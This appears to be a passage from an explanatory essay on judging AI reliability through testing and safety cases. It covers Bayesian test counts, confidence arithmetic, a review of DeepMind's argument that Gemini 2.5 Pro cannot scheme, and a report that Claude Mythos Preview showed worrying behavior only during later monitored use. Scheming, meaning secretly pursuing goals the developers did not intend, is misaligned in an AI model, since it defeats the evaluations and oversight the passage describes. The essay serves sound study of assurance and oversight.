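With other starting beliefs, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calculates that about 47,000 to 52,000 tests are needed to support a limit of one failure in 10,000. It also discusses how to treat test results after a failure. Engineers might fix the fault, discard the old results and start testing again, but it is more conservative to keep all the results and assume that the fix achieved nothing. Suppose a student fails 10 of its first 3,000 checks, the developer retrains it, and it passes the next 3,000. The new results alone put the violation rate below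 0.1%, but both sets together put it only below 0.28%.

The paper on correlated tests shows that a long clean record can even reduce confidence when an assessor doubts that the tests are independent and rules out the possibility that the system has no faults. Doubt about detection power has a similar effect. For example, an evaluator might think that a new student belongs to one of four groups.

| Kind of student | Initial probability | Checks it fails |
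|---|---|---|
| Good, with occasional errors | 40% | 0.5% |
| Flawless | 10% | None |
| Bad and inconsistent | 40% | 10% |
| Bad but perfectly consistent | 10% | None |

The evaluator initially gives the student a 50% chance of being good or flawless. After 50 clean checks, this rises to 80%, because a bad, inconsistent student would almost certainly have failed by then. Further clean checks lower it to 57% after 500 and back to 50% after 3,000. By then, a good student with occasional errors would have failed about 15 checks. That leaves only flawless students and perfectly consistent bad ones, both of which pass every check. If the evaluator had ruled out a flawless student from the start, its confidence in the student would have fallen almost to zero.

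*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related method to language models, using sets of priors rather than a single one. Such methods can prevent overconfidence, but they can't tell an evaluator what the detection power is. If the evaluator can't defend any lower limit on that power, the most pessimistic prior puts it at zero, and the clean record adds nothing to the case for trust.

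### Safety cases for AI

This evidence becomes part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear engineers have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have recently adopted the idea. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize the AI versions for presenting a system as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it before release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests.

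Developers know how they trained a network, even though they can't design it part by part like an aircraft engine. That knowledge can remove doubts that more testing can't. For example, training records can show whether consistency was a goal of the student's training, which affects how much its consistent answers count as evidence.

A safety case that depends on several conditions needs very strong evidence for each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks, with seven components that all have to hold. Being 95% confident in the whole part requires 99.3% confidence in each component, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach this level for components that involve judgments about an uncertain future. An evaluator who was 95%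 sure of having resolved each of the five doubts in the table on clean checks would be only 77% sure of having resolved all five, if they are independent. Barrett and colleagues suggest that separate lines of argument for the same claim might help, because the claim can still be supported if one of them fails.

They used Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method that combines a positive argument with a search for doubts. It requires assessors to ask how far each piece of evidence would also support the opposite claim. This is the severity requirement again, because a clean record that supports "the student is consistently wrong" as well as "the student is right" is weak evidence for either.

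In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers applied the method to a published case. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that the model would need both awareness of its own situation and the ability to act as stealthily as the best humans, and tests had indicated that it lacked at least one of these.

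The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm without stealth and found them among ordinary accidents. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Neither accident depended on stealth, so even perfect evidence that a model lacks stealth would not rule out severe harm. The claim did not follow from the test results, and further tests of stealth could not fix that.

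Two of the reviewers also assessed whether each test result was more likely if the claim it supported was true than if it was false. They found this valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the resulting numbers weren't directly useful. This suggests that considering severity when examining evidence is currently more useful than calculating it.

### Uses that need no certificate

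One-sided evidence is most useful for decisions that don't depend on proving superiority. A developer with many candidate students can reject those that fail the most checks. Some rejected students may be better than those that remain, but this matters little if new candidates are easy to produce. If a requirement is absolute, such as never deleting a user's files, one verified violation is enough to reject a student. The developer should then assess the remaining students with different checks.

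Evidence of errors also helps developers find and repair faults. For this purpose, they don't need a representative sample and should choose the questions most likely to make the student fail. Zhao distinguishes this kind of testing from *acceptance testing*, which estimates how often a system will fail in use, and warns against judging reliability by the number of faults. He cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Repairing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

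New evidence can justify withdrawing trust granted on other grounds. Anthropic (2026) lists experience with earlier models among the evidence in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Such experience is a reasonable starting point, but a new model may behave differently. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company, and the most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored use. The early period without such behavior was too short to reveal problems that arise in long tasks.

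The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that a safety case state in advance which observations would invalidate it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. In the process, they withdrew an assurance about human oversight that the case had inherited.

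For a student, the rule could be numerical. Suppose people trust it partly because its violation rate appears to be at most 0.1%. They should then expect no more than one violation on average in the next 1,000 independent checks, and the chance of five or more would be less than 0.4%. Five violations would be strong evidence that the violation rate is higher than people assumed when they decided to trust the student. That wouldn't show that the student is worse than its supervisor, but it would be reason enough to stop relying on the student until someone finds the cause.
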